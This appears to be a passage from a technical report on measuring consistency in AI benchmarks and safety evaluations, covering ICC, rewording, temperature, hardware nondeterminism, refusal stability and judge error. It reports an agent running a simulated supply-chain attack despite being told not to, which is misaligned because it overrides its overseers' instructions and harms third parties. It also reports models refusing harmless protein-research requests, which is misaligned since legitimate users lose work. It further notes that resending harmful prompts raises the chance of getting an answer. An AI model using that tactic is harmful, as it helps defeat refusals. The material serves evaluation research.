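| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 10 | 27% in five runs* | 11–16%* | 0.65–0.77* |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 64 | not given | 11%* | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 64 | not given | 19%* | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 64 | not given | 9%* | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 64 | not given | 18%* | 0.50 |
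| GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 63.5% | 64 | not given | 13%* | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1, PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | 50.0%* | 4 | 59% | 32%* | 0.35* |
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks | 58.3% | 20 | 25%* | 7%* | 0.85* |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 20 | 80%* | 26%* | 0.47* |

The share of mixed items depends on the number of runs, because a rare failure is more likely to turn up in 20 runs than in four, so the column for two runs is a fairer comparison. Its values are twice the within-item variance, and under the equal-chance reading they would be close to 50% for systems with a pass rate near one half. Those systems are all well below that figure but above zero. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath, with an ICC of about 0.74, also fit this pattern.

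### Does task length matter?

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, so we might expect more mixed results on them. GPT-5's results on GAIA fit this. The share of questions on which two runs differ rises from 11% on the easiest level to 13% on the middle level and 19% on the hardest, while the ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.75 to 0.63. GPT-4o's results don't fit. Its ICC rises from 0.56 to 0.66 before dropping to 0.30, and its runs differ least often on the hardest level, where it nearly always fails.

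The simulator questions show both effects in a single agent. GPT-5.1 had mixed results on 47% of questions when the simulator's output was at most 10,000 characters. The share rose to 61% for outputs of up to 20,000 characters and 74% for outputs of up to 50,000. All seven questions with outputs of 50,000 to 100,000 characters had mixed results. Mixed results were less common for the longest outputs, those above 250,000 characters, because GPT-5.1 failed every time on eight of those 23 questions.

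Mixed results can become more common and then less common again as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. It has a 95% chance of success on a one-step task, 49% on a 14-step task and 5% on a 60-step task. Two runs will differ about half the time on the 14-step task, but only about 10% of the time on the other two.

Chance therefore matters most for tasks near the limit of what a system can do. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 covers tasks of about that difficulty. METR's full set also includes many tasks that are much easier or harder for GPT-5, so the share of tasks with mixed results across the full set is probably below a third.

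### Do tools and scaffolds matter?

The measurements don't show a clear difference in consistency between agents and models that simply answer a question. On FRAMES, web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 38.2% to 63.5%, but its ICC rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. GPT-4.1's ICC on programming problems, which it answered without acting as an agent, was 0.78, within the range for agents.

The choice of scaffold can matter more. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified problems in nano-agent but 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Its results in R2E-Gym were also less consistent. At temperature 0, allowing five attempts raised its success rate there from 35.4% to 60.3%, the largest gain in any of the 12 set-ups. A beta curve that matches these two figures has an ICC of about 0.50, compared with 0.72 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature.

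The other models show the same pattern. If we average over all six set-ups for each scaffold, the standard deviations between full runs imply a within-item variance of 0.064 for nano-agent and 0.124 for R2E-Gym. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. R2E-Gym allows an agent 100 tool calls and nano-agent allows 500, but the experiment doesn't show whether this limit causes the difference.

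Some prompting methods search through many partial solutions and ask a language model which are the most promising. Potatmitis and colleagues found that these judgments cause some of the variation in scores. When they replaced the judgments with an exact check on an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24, all three search methods they tested scored higher and varied less from run to run. More reasoning effort increased the cost without reliably improving the scores or making them steadier.

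### Are stronger models more consistent?

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent, because Devstral-2 had a higher pass rate than DeepSWE-preview and gained less from extra attempts, but the two models ran in different scaffolds. When both ran in R2E-Gym, their pass rates were nearly the same, and Devstral-2 gained more from five attempts (24.9 points, against 18.5 for DeepSWE-preview). This comparison is also imperfect, because the temperatures differed.

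Mustahsan and colleagues tested seven models on the same 50 GAIA questions. Accuracy ranged from 13% for Qwen3-235B to 59% for GPT-5, but the ICC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.77. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same ICC, although GPT-5 answered one and a half times as many questions correctly. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar pass rates on the business tasks but very different ICCs. A model's pass rate is therefore not a reliable guide to its ICC.

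Potamitis and colleagues found that the larger of two related models, such as GPT-5 Mini compared with GPT-5 Nano, scored higher on average and varied less from run to run. The higher scores may explain some of the lower variation. Within-item variance can be as high as 0.25 when the pass rate is 50%, but no higher than 0.09 when it is 90%. Full-run scores can therefore become steadier as a model improves, even if its ICC stays the same.

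### What does training change?

Further training can raise a model's pass rate by making occasional successes reliable, or by giving the model a chance on items it could not solve before. These two changes have opposite effects on the ICC. In the earlier mixture of 40 safe, 40 uncertain and 20 hopeless items, making all the uncertain items safe raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% and the ICC to 1. Unlimited retries would still solve 80% of the items. If training instead makes the hopeless items uncertain, the pass rate rises to 70% and the ICC falls to 0.29, but unlimited retries would now solve every item.

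Pass rates before and after training can't show how much of each has happened, so we need repeated runs of both models. Bjarnason and colleagues report such runs for Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which developers made from it. At the recommended temperatures, the pass rate in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in training, was 23.9% for Qwen3-32B and 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview. In nano-agent, a scaffold not used in training, it rose from 16.4% to 31.4%, so the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar scaffold.

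Qwen3-32B's pass@5 isn't reported, but no set-up gained more than 24.9 points from five attempts, so in R2E-Gym Qwen3-32B can have solved at most 48.8% of the problems at least once. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9%, at least four points more.

If Qwen3-32B already solved a problem half the time, it would have a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so such problems can't explain much of this gap. Training must also have helped with problems that the model rarely or never solved. Telling those two cases apart would take hundreds of runs of both models on the same problems.

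The benefit of this training also depended on the temperature. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% of problems in R2E-Gym, fewer than the 22.3% solved by the model it came from. In nano-agent it still solved more, but its lead shrank from 15 points to 4.

A large improvement in accuracy can raise or lower within-item variance. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy on GAIA's easiest level rose from 22.7% to 62.3%, and the share of questions on which two runs differ fell from 16% to 11%. On the hardest level that share rose, because GPT-4o almost always failed those questions and GPT-5 solves many of them only some of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are separate models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

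## Does a reliably solved item stay solved when the wording or settings change?

When a system solves an item in 20 runs out of 20, all the runs use the same wording, temperature and scaffold. The item's chance of success, p, applies to that combination. Someone with the same problem will usually phrase it differently, and repeating the benchmark's own prompt can't show whether the system would still succeed.

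### Task, wording and chance

Suppose a system answers a question correctly ten times out of ten, then fails ten times out of ten when an evaluator rewords the question without changing its meaning. A benchmark that included only one of the wordings would record the question as always solved or never solved, depending on which wording it used. Either result would raise the between-item variance, even though the difference comes from the wording rather than the task.

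To separate the two, we can let the chance of success, p, depend on both the task and the wording. The table shows how many of ten runs passed for each of five invented tasks under two wordings, A and B. We assume that half of all reasonable wordings of a task behave like A and half like B, and that the pass rate over ten runs equals the true chance of success.

| Task | Passes in wording A | Passes in wording B | Average over wordings |
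|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The pass rate is 50%, so a single result has a variance of 0.25, which now has three parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between wordings of a task + chance within a wording

The task part is the variance of the last column. Tasks 1 and 5 each lie 0.5 from the average, which gives (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10. Only tasks 2 and 3 depend on the wording, which adds 0.10, and only task 4 varies from run to run, which adds 0.05.

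An evaluator who tested only wording A would also attribute 0.05 of the 0.25 variance to chance, but would attribute the other 0.20 to differences between items and report an ICC of 0.80. The tasks themselves account for only 0.10 of the variance, or 40%. More runs of wording A would make the 0.80 estimate more precise, but they couldn't separate the effect of a task from the effect of its wording.

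Comparing the pass rates of the two wordings wouldn't reveal it either, because both are 50%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across identical runs separately from robustness to rewording. Their robustness score is the pass rate on reworded prompts divided by the pass rate on the originals, capped at 1. The five tasks would score 1, even though two of them reverse completely.

Comparing pairs of runs separates the effect of wording from chance. Two runs of the same wording give different results with a probability of twice the variance due to chance. If the runs instead use two wordings drawn at random, the probability is twice the sum of the variance due to chance and the variance due to wording. The variance due to wording is therefore half the difference between the two probabilities.

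### Seven wordings, five answers to each

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. They used 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 102 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

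In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers were nearly all wrong and could seldom differ in correctness.

On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. Halving these rates gives a variance of 0.033 from chance alone and 0.086 from chance and wording together. Wording therefore contributed 0.053, more than chance did. If the pass rate was about 50%, repeating a single wording would give an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.87, but differences between questions would account for only about 66% of the variance.

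Rewording a prompt between attempts also affects the results of retries. Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts that each used a different wording with five attempts that all used the same wording. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of all five succeeding by 0.5 to 11.3 points. When every attempt uses the same prompt, pass@k therefore tends to understate the chance that a user will succeed at least once by rephrasing, and pass^k tends to overstate how reliable the system is for people who phrase things differently.

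In a larger experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave 18 to 21 models each wording once, at temperature 0. The typical model got some wordings right and others wrong on 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 20% of GSM8K questions. Some of this variation is still chance. When they reran four of the set-ups on GSM8K without changing anything, the number of wordings answered correctly differed on 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

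Resending a failed prompt unchanged may be a poor test of whether a model can do the task. Of the GSM8K questions that the typical model failed in the benchmark's own wording, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording and 28% correctly in most wordings. A few of these successes may be luck, since each question had several alternative wordings.

Models with nearly the same average score can also differ in how much they depend on phrasing. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points across all wordings. But LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher when credit required correct answers on five out of five wordings, and 9.3 points lower when it required only one.

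### Why benchmark averages can look stable

Messing found a much smaller effect of wording on MMLU. Pass rates ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions, and everything related to the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance.

These figures are compatible with those of Faghih and colleagues. Messing changed the instructions around each question but not the question itself. He also divided up the variance of an average over many items. A wording that helps on some items and hurts on others changes such an average little, as in the five-task table. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model would still solve any particular item after rewording.

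But averages are not always stable. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points.

### Is a reworded task still the same task?

A reworded item may be a different task. If the rewording drops a condition or makes the request clearer, a different result is not evidence of sensitivity to phrasing.

The objection holds for some rewordings. Messing tried a fifth version of the MMLU instructions that didn't ask the model to answer with a letter, and many responses ran past the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded this version because, under his rules, all versions must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

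*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports results on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and its pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. But they took the criteria from the grading script, so the new instructions changed the task by adding information that the originals lacked. The gains still suggest that some apparent randomness comes from vague instructions, which an agent may interpret differently from run to run while the grader accepts only one interpretation.

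Evaluators can check whether two wordings are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write alternative wordings. They kept an alternative only if other language models judged that it had the same meaning as the original and a separate program found that each version implied the other. Human annotators judged 1,072 pairs and agreed with this process on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark.

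The remaining errors are too few to explain the result for Qwen-3 8B. Agreement on TruthfulQA was 98.0%. If 2% of the wordings had changed the question, about 4% of pairs would include one, which could add at most 4 points to the disagreement rate. The gap between different and repeated wordings was 10.6 points, though errors at this rate could explain a gap of two or three points.

The size of the wording part still depends on which wordings the evaluator chooses. Faghih and colleagues weighted machine-written English paraphrases equally, but real users may favour phrasings that are easier or harder for the model. A user who wants to know whether a system can do a job needs an average over the ways people might ask for it, even if the data can also be described consistently by treating each wording as a separate item with its own p.

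### Changes around the task

Evaluators can apply the same split to any feature of the set-up that shouldn't affect the result. In the OSWorld study, researchers compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with a set of one unchanged run and two runs with only cosmetic changes to the desktop. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that may be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

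A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After Messing accounted for how good each model and scaffold was overall, the effects of particular pairings on the score still had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A gap of that size between two models in one scaffold might disappear or reverse in another.

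### What temperature 0 does to p

Some evaluators set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against this unless evaluators want to study the model at that temperature. For example, a model might answer a set of true-or-false questions with a single token each, with its chance of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0.

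The pass rate stays at 50%, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) rises from 0.33 to 1. The model now appears to solve a fixed subset, although its knowledge has not increased. It now always fails a question on which it had a 40% chance of success, so retrying that question no longer helps.

The pass rate can change too. If the items' chances of success are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average pass rate is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature 0. Each figure is correct only for its own setting. Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it.

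The effect of lowering the temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely final answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 51% of the time and method B 49% of the time. Method A leads to the right answer in 30% of runs and method B in 90%, so p, the overall chance of success, is about 0.59. At temperature 0 the model always starts with A, and if the most likely continuation from there leads to a wrong answer, p falls to 0.

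Tests of three smaller agents in the OSWorld study show that changing the settings can improve or worsen results. The researchers ran the agents at a temperature of 0.7 and then at 0, using software that gives identical replies to identical inputs.

| Agent | Pass rate at 0.7 | Pass rate at 0 | pass^3 at 0.7 | pass^3 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
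| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

At temperature 0, pass^3 is well below the pass rate for all three agents, whereas the two would be equal if each agent solved a fixed subset of tasks. After one success, the next two runs both succeed only 57% of the time for Qwen, 69% for OpenCUA and 71% for UI-TARS. Since the models' replies to identical inputs don't vary, the differences between runs presumably begin with what appears on the screen.

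### Why identical requests can still get different answers

Most services don't use such software, so rounding can change their models' answers even at temperature 0, as it did with the request about Richard Feynman. With rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, so adding 4 twice still gives 1230. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

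A model's output can vary even when the same prompt is repeated with the same settings. A common explanation is that a chip divides long sums among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this because a model's calculations rarely add numbers in order of arrival, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

The batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, varies. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several of them, which changes how the numbers are grouped and therefore how the result is rounded. In one speed test, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the faster of two versions that keep the grouping fixed took 42 seconds.

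*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can change which word a model produces. In one run, the two most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". In the example with methods A and B, such a switch would turn a certain failure into a likely success.

One study ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points in the 16-bit format.

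Rounding is more likely to change an answer when the answer is long or when the top candidates for the next token are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a significant effect on token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but a negligible one near 0 or 1.

A hosted model's answers can vary a lot even when the user changes nothing. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right every time on 44, wrong every time on 12, and right on some runs and wrong on others for the remaining 44. Together with its median score of 69%, these counts imply an ICC between about 0.4 and 0.8, similar to the values for systems with ordinary sampling. GPT-3.5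 Turbo was inconsistent on only five of the same questions. Some of the variation may come from the grader, which used hand-written rules to find the answer in each response.

Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 46 of those questions when it ran on a hosted service, but its output was deterministic when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations. Run-to-run variation at temperature 0 can therefore depend on the hosting as well as the model. An evaluator using a private server with little other traffic might measure an ICC of 1 for a model that gives its users inconsistent results, and further runs on that server would only reproduce the first.

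## What does a refusal rate mean?

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a test. It may always answer the same 2% of requests, or it may answer every request 2% of the time. In the first case, the model answers those 2% on the first try, and repeating any other request doesn't help. In the second case, someone who sends one request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, because 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.64.

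### The same 98%, with different faults

Here p is the chance that the model answers a given prompt, rather than the chance that it passes a task. The table shows how many of 1,000 harmful prompts the model would answer at least once.

| How p is distributed | 1 request each | 10 requests each | 50 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts at 1, the rest at 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 prompts at 0.2, the rest at 0 | 20 | 89 | 100 |
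| All prompts at 0.02 | 20 | 183 | 636 |

An evaluator who sends each prompt once sees only the first column. If she resends just the 20 prompts that the model answered, it should answer all 20 again in the first case, about four in the second and usually none in the third. This check takes only 20 more requests, but it can't identify the 80 prompts in the second case that the model could have answered but happened to refuse.

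If the model always answers the same 20 prompts, it probably fails to recognise some kind of request as harmful. The developer can look for what the prompts have in common, train the model on similar ones and test it again. Limiting how often a user can repeat a request would not help.

If every prompt has a 2% chance of being answered, no particular topic needs fixing. Limiting repeated requests helps, and so does adding a second safeguard that fails independently of the first. If a filter blocked 98% of the answers the model gave, the chance of an answer getting through would fall to 0.04% per request and about 2% over 50 requests.

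### Asking 876 harmful questions 20 times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often small models change their response to the same harmful request. He gave 876 prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The last five columns show the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once.

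| Model | Refusal rate | All 20 responses | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |

Qwen 3 refused most often, yet its label changed on more prompts than any other model's. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model refuses consistently.

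Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he counted them as full answers, it fell to 17.8%.

In Larsen's figures, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a prompt and a model (13%) produced at least one full answer in 20 responses, and full answers made up about 6% of all responses. The share of combinations with a full answer would have been about 6% if each model had always answered a fixed subset of prompts and never the rest, and about 65% if each model had an equal chance on every prompt. So for most combinations, repeating the request 20 times did not produce a full answer. But nearly nine in ten of the combinations that did produce one also produced something else, so a single request could easily have missed the problem. Larsen estimates that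 the median number of requests needed for a first full answer to these prompts is two.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent category, perhaps because it is unclear whether answering them is harmful. A changed label is less worrying on a request for song lyrics than on a request about weapons, but the totals do not distinguish the two.

### How much of the change comes from the judge?

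A label can change because the model responds differently or because the judge labels the same response differently. Larsen could separate these causes for some prompts at temperature 0, where a model sometimes wrote exactly the same response five times. Llama did this on 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on one. Qwen 2.5 did it on 154, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine.

At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have changed the label on about 51 of the 876 prompts, which is well over half of the changes. At temperature 1.0, where about 200 prompts changed label, the same rate would explain about a quarter of the changes. Both estimates are rough, because prompts that always produce the same text may be unusual. For Llama, nearly all the changes seem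 to have come from the model.

Evaluators can make this check on every prompt by grading each response twice. Suppose two gradings of the same response differ 3% of the time, and gradings of two separate responses to the same prompt differ 8% of the time. Halving these figures gives a variance of 0.015 from the judge and 0.040 from the judge and the model together, which leaves 0.025 for the model. The rest of the total variance lies between prompts. Evaluators need the second grading even if they set the judge's temperature to 0, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges with fixed settings still changed their verdicts.

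Having one judge grade each response twice detects only inconsistency. If the judge makes the same mistake both times, the grades agree and the mistake looks like a property of the prompt. Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels. The two models refused 87% of the time according to Llama 3.1 70B's labels and 80% according to Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

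Judge errors matter most when refusals are nearly universal. Let a be the true share of responses that are answers, s the share of answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of refusals that it mistakes for answers. Then:

reported answer rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

If a model refuses every prompt and the judge mistakes 2% of refusals for answers, the reported refusal rate is 98%. If the judge always misreads the responses to the same prompts, the model would seem to have a gap in its training. If the judge errs at random, the model would seem to have a 2% chance of answering any given prompt.

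Solving for a gives (reported answer rate − f) / (s − f), so an evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can correct the average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of responses.

Adding judges from other developers catches some of the mistakes that one judge repeats. *Pinned and Still Unstable* examined 15 pairs of models for which the researchers expected a particular winner. The expected winner came out ahead in every rerun of the main judge for 12 pairs, but it came out ahead with every judge for only eight. For AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which the choice of judge mattered most, Messing projected that three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual design. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only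 another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Judges can share mistakes, though. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, which can also reveal mistakes that all the judges make.

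Some evaluators search for typical refusal phrases instead of using a judge. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on a large set of prompts. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% with a judge, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, so phrase matching missed some of its refusals and gave a rate of 7.0%, against 11.5% with a judge.

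### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Larsen's percentages are a poor guide to current frontier models. His four models are small and old, and he ran them without a system prompt or a provider's filters. He leaves open whether larger models are more consistent.

Newer measurements show both patterns. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models, most of them frontier models, 141 requests for help with protein research. The proteins ranged from harmless human ones to toxins, but every request had a legitimate purpose. Each model responded to each request five times at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both refused 75% of the time, and their results differed on only six of 703 matched attempts. Even if each model had treated all requests at the same risk level alike, with an equal chance of refusing each one, about 140 would have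 differed. Two runs of the same model would, on average, differ no more often than this, so the ICC is at least about 0.98. That is very close to a fixed subset. (The paper's own ICC of 0.022 pools models with very different refusal rates, so it doesn't describe the consistency of any one model.)

The consistency may come from Anthropic's filters rather than from the models. A hosted model's refusal rate can combine the model's own refusals with blocks by separate software that checks the request or the response. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If the filter's decision depends only on the prompt, it blocks the same prompts on every run, though the model's own refusals may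 still vary.

Other systems are less consistent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested agents in 16 deployed set-ups, counted filter blocks separately, and found that refusals varied between runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a test at temperature 0 and found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the average scores barely moved.

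There is little data on how frontier models respond when sent the same plainly harmful request more than once. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, and sent each one five times. Seven models each refused all 75 times, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rate. That interval treats the 75 responses as independent. If each prompt's result is fixed, there are only 15 independent observations, and the same formula gives a lower limit of about 80%. A model that always answers a fixed 2% of such prompts would have a 74% chance of refusing all 15, while a model with a 2% chance of answering each time would have a 22% chance of refusing all 75 times.

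### From a thousand prompts to many users

A model that answers one harmful request in 100,000 will look perfect in most tests, but it has a 63% chance of answering at least once in 100,000 requests. If each request is a new prompt drawn at random, this figure depends only on the model's average chance of answering a prompt. How that chance varies across prompts still matters, because it determines whether a small test can detect the problem.

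Suppose a model answers an average of one in 10,000 prompts and refuses the rest, and an evaluator sends it 1,000 different prompts 100 times each. If every prompt has the same chance of being answered, she should see about ten answers. If the model always answers one particular prompt in 10,000 and always refuses the others, there is a 90% chance that her test includes no prompt it answers, and repeating the same prompts more times won't help.

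In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate what such a test would miss. They first measure p for each prompt, even when p is so small that a few attempts are very unlikely to produce an answer. They can calculate p for one specified output directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but for outputs in general they have to sample many responses.

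They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values of p, plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as dangerous. They extend the line to forecast p for rarer prompts. On such a line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose p is 0.1% for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. The forecast is then 3.1 for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000, or a p of about 5%, and 2.0 for the most dangerous in 100,000, or about 13%.

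Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

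Most of those tests used the probability of one specified output. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each one contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest p would exceed one half.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the most dangerous in the test. They also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the evaluator, but people trying to misuse a model may change their requests in response to what it refuses. Jones and colleagues could check the forecasts only on groups of prompts up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while a widely used model receives billions of requests.

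### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is a failure, and who it affects depends on how the refusals are spread across requests. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing any harmless request, all users meet an occasional refusal and can usually get past it by asking again. But Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step ends the job. At that rate, about a third of 20-step jobs would fail. If the model instead always refuses the same 2% of requests, most users will never notice, but a few can't use the model for their work at all.

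The protein requests look more like the second case. On harmless human proteins, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Nearly all of the increase came from 23 prompts, 21 of them about harmless proteins, that the older model usually answered and the newer one usually refused.

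Even a filter can produce a mixture. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused some harmless requests containing lists of digits as a cybersecurity risk. In some tests the refusals were spread unevenly across all the contexts, while in others the system refused every request in certain contexts. The system refused none of one set of requests when the digits were written compactly, but 44% of them when the digits had spaces between them.

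Rates of unwanted actions by agents have the same ambiguity. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the model completed a simulated attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs. This could mean that a few scenarios always lead to an attack or that all of them sometimes do. We would need the number of runs and attacks in each scenario to tell which.

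## How many runs are needed, and what should a report state?

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on what she wants to estimate. Every extra run gives her a more precise estimate of the pass rate on the benchmark's own items. But if she wants to estimate the pass rate on new items of the same kind, extra runs soon stop helping, and she can narrow the margin of error only by adding items.

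### Two targets, two margins of error

NIST calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has n items and the system runs R times on each. For benchmark accuracy, only chance within items matters. The score of one full run has a variance equal to the within-item variance divided by n, as before, and averaging R runs divides this by R:

variance for these items = within / (nR)

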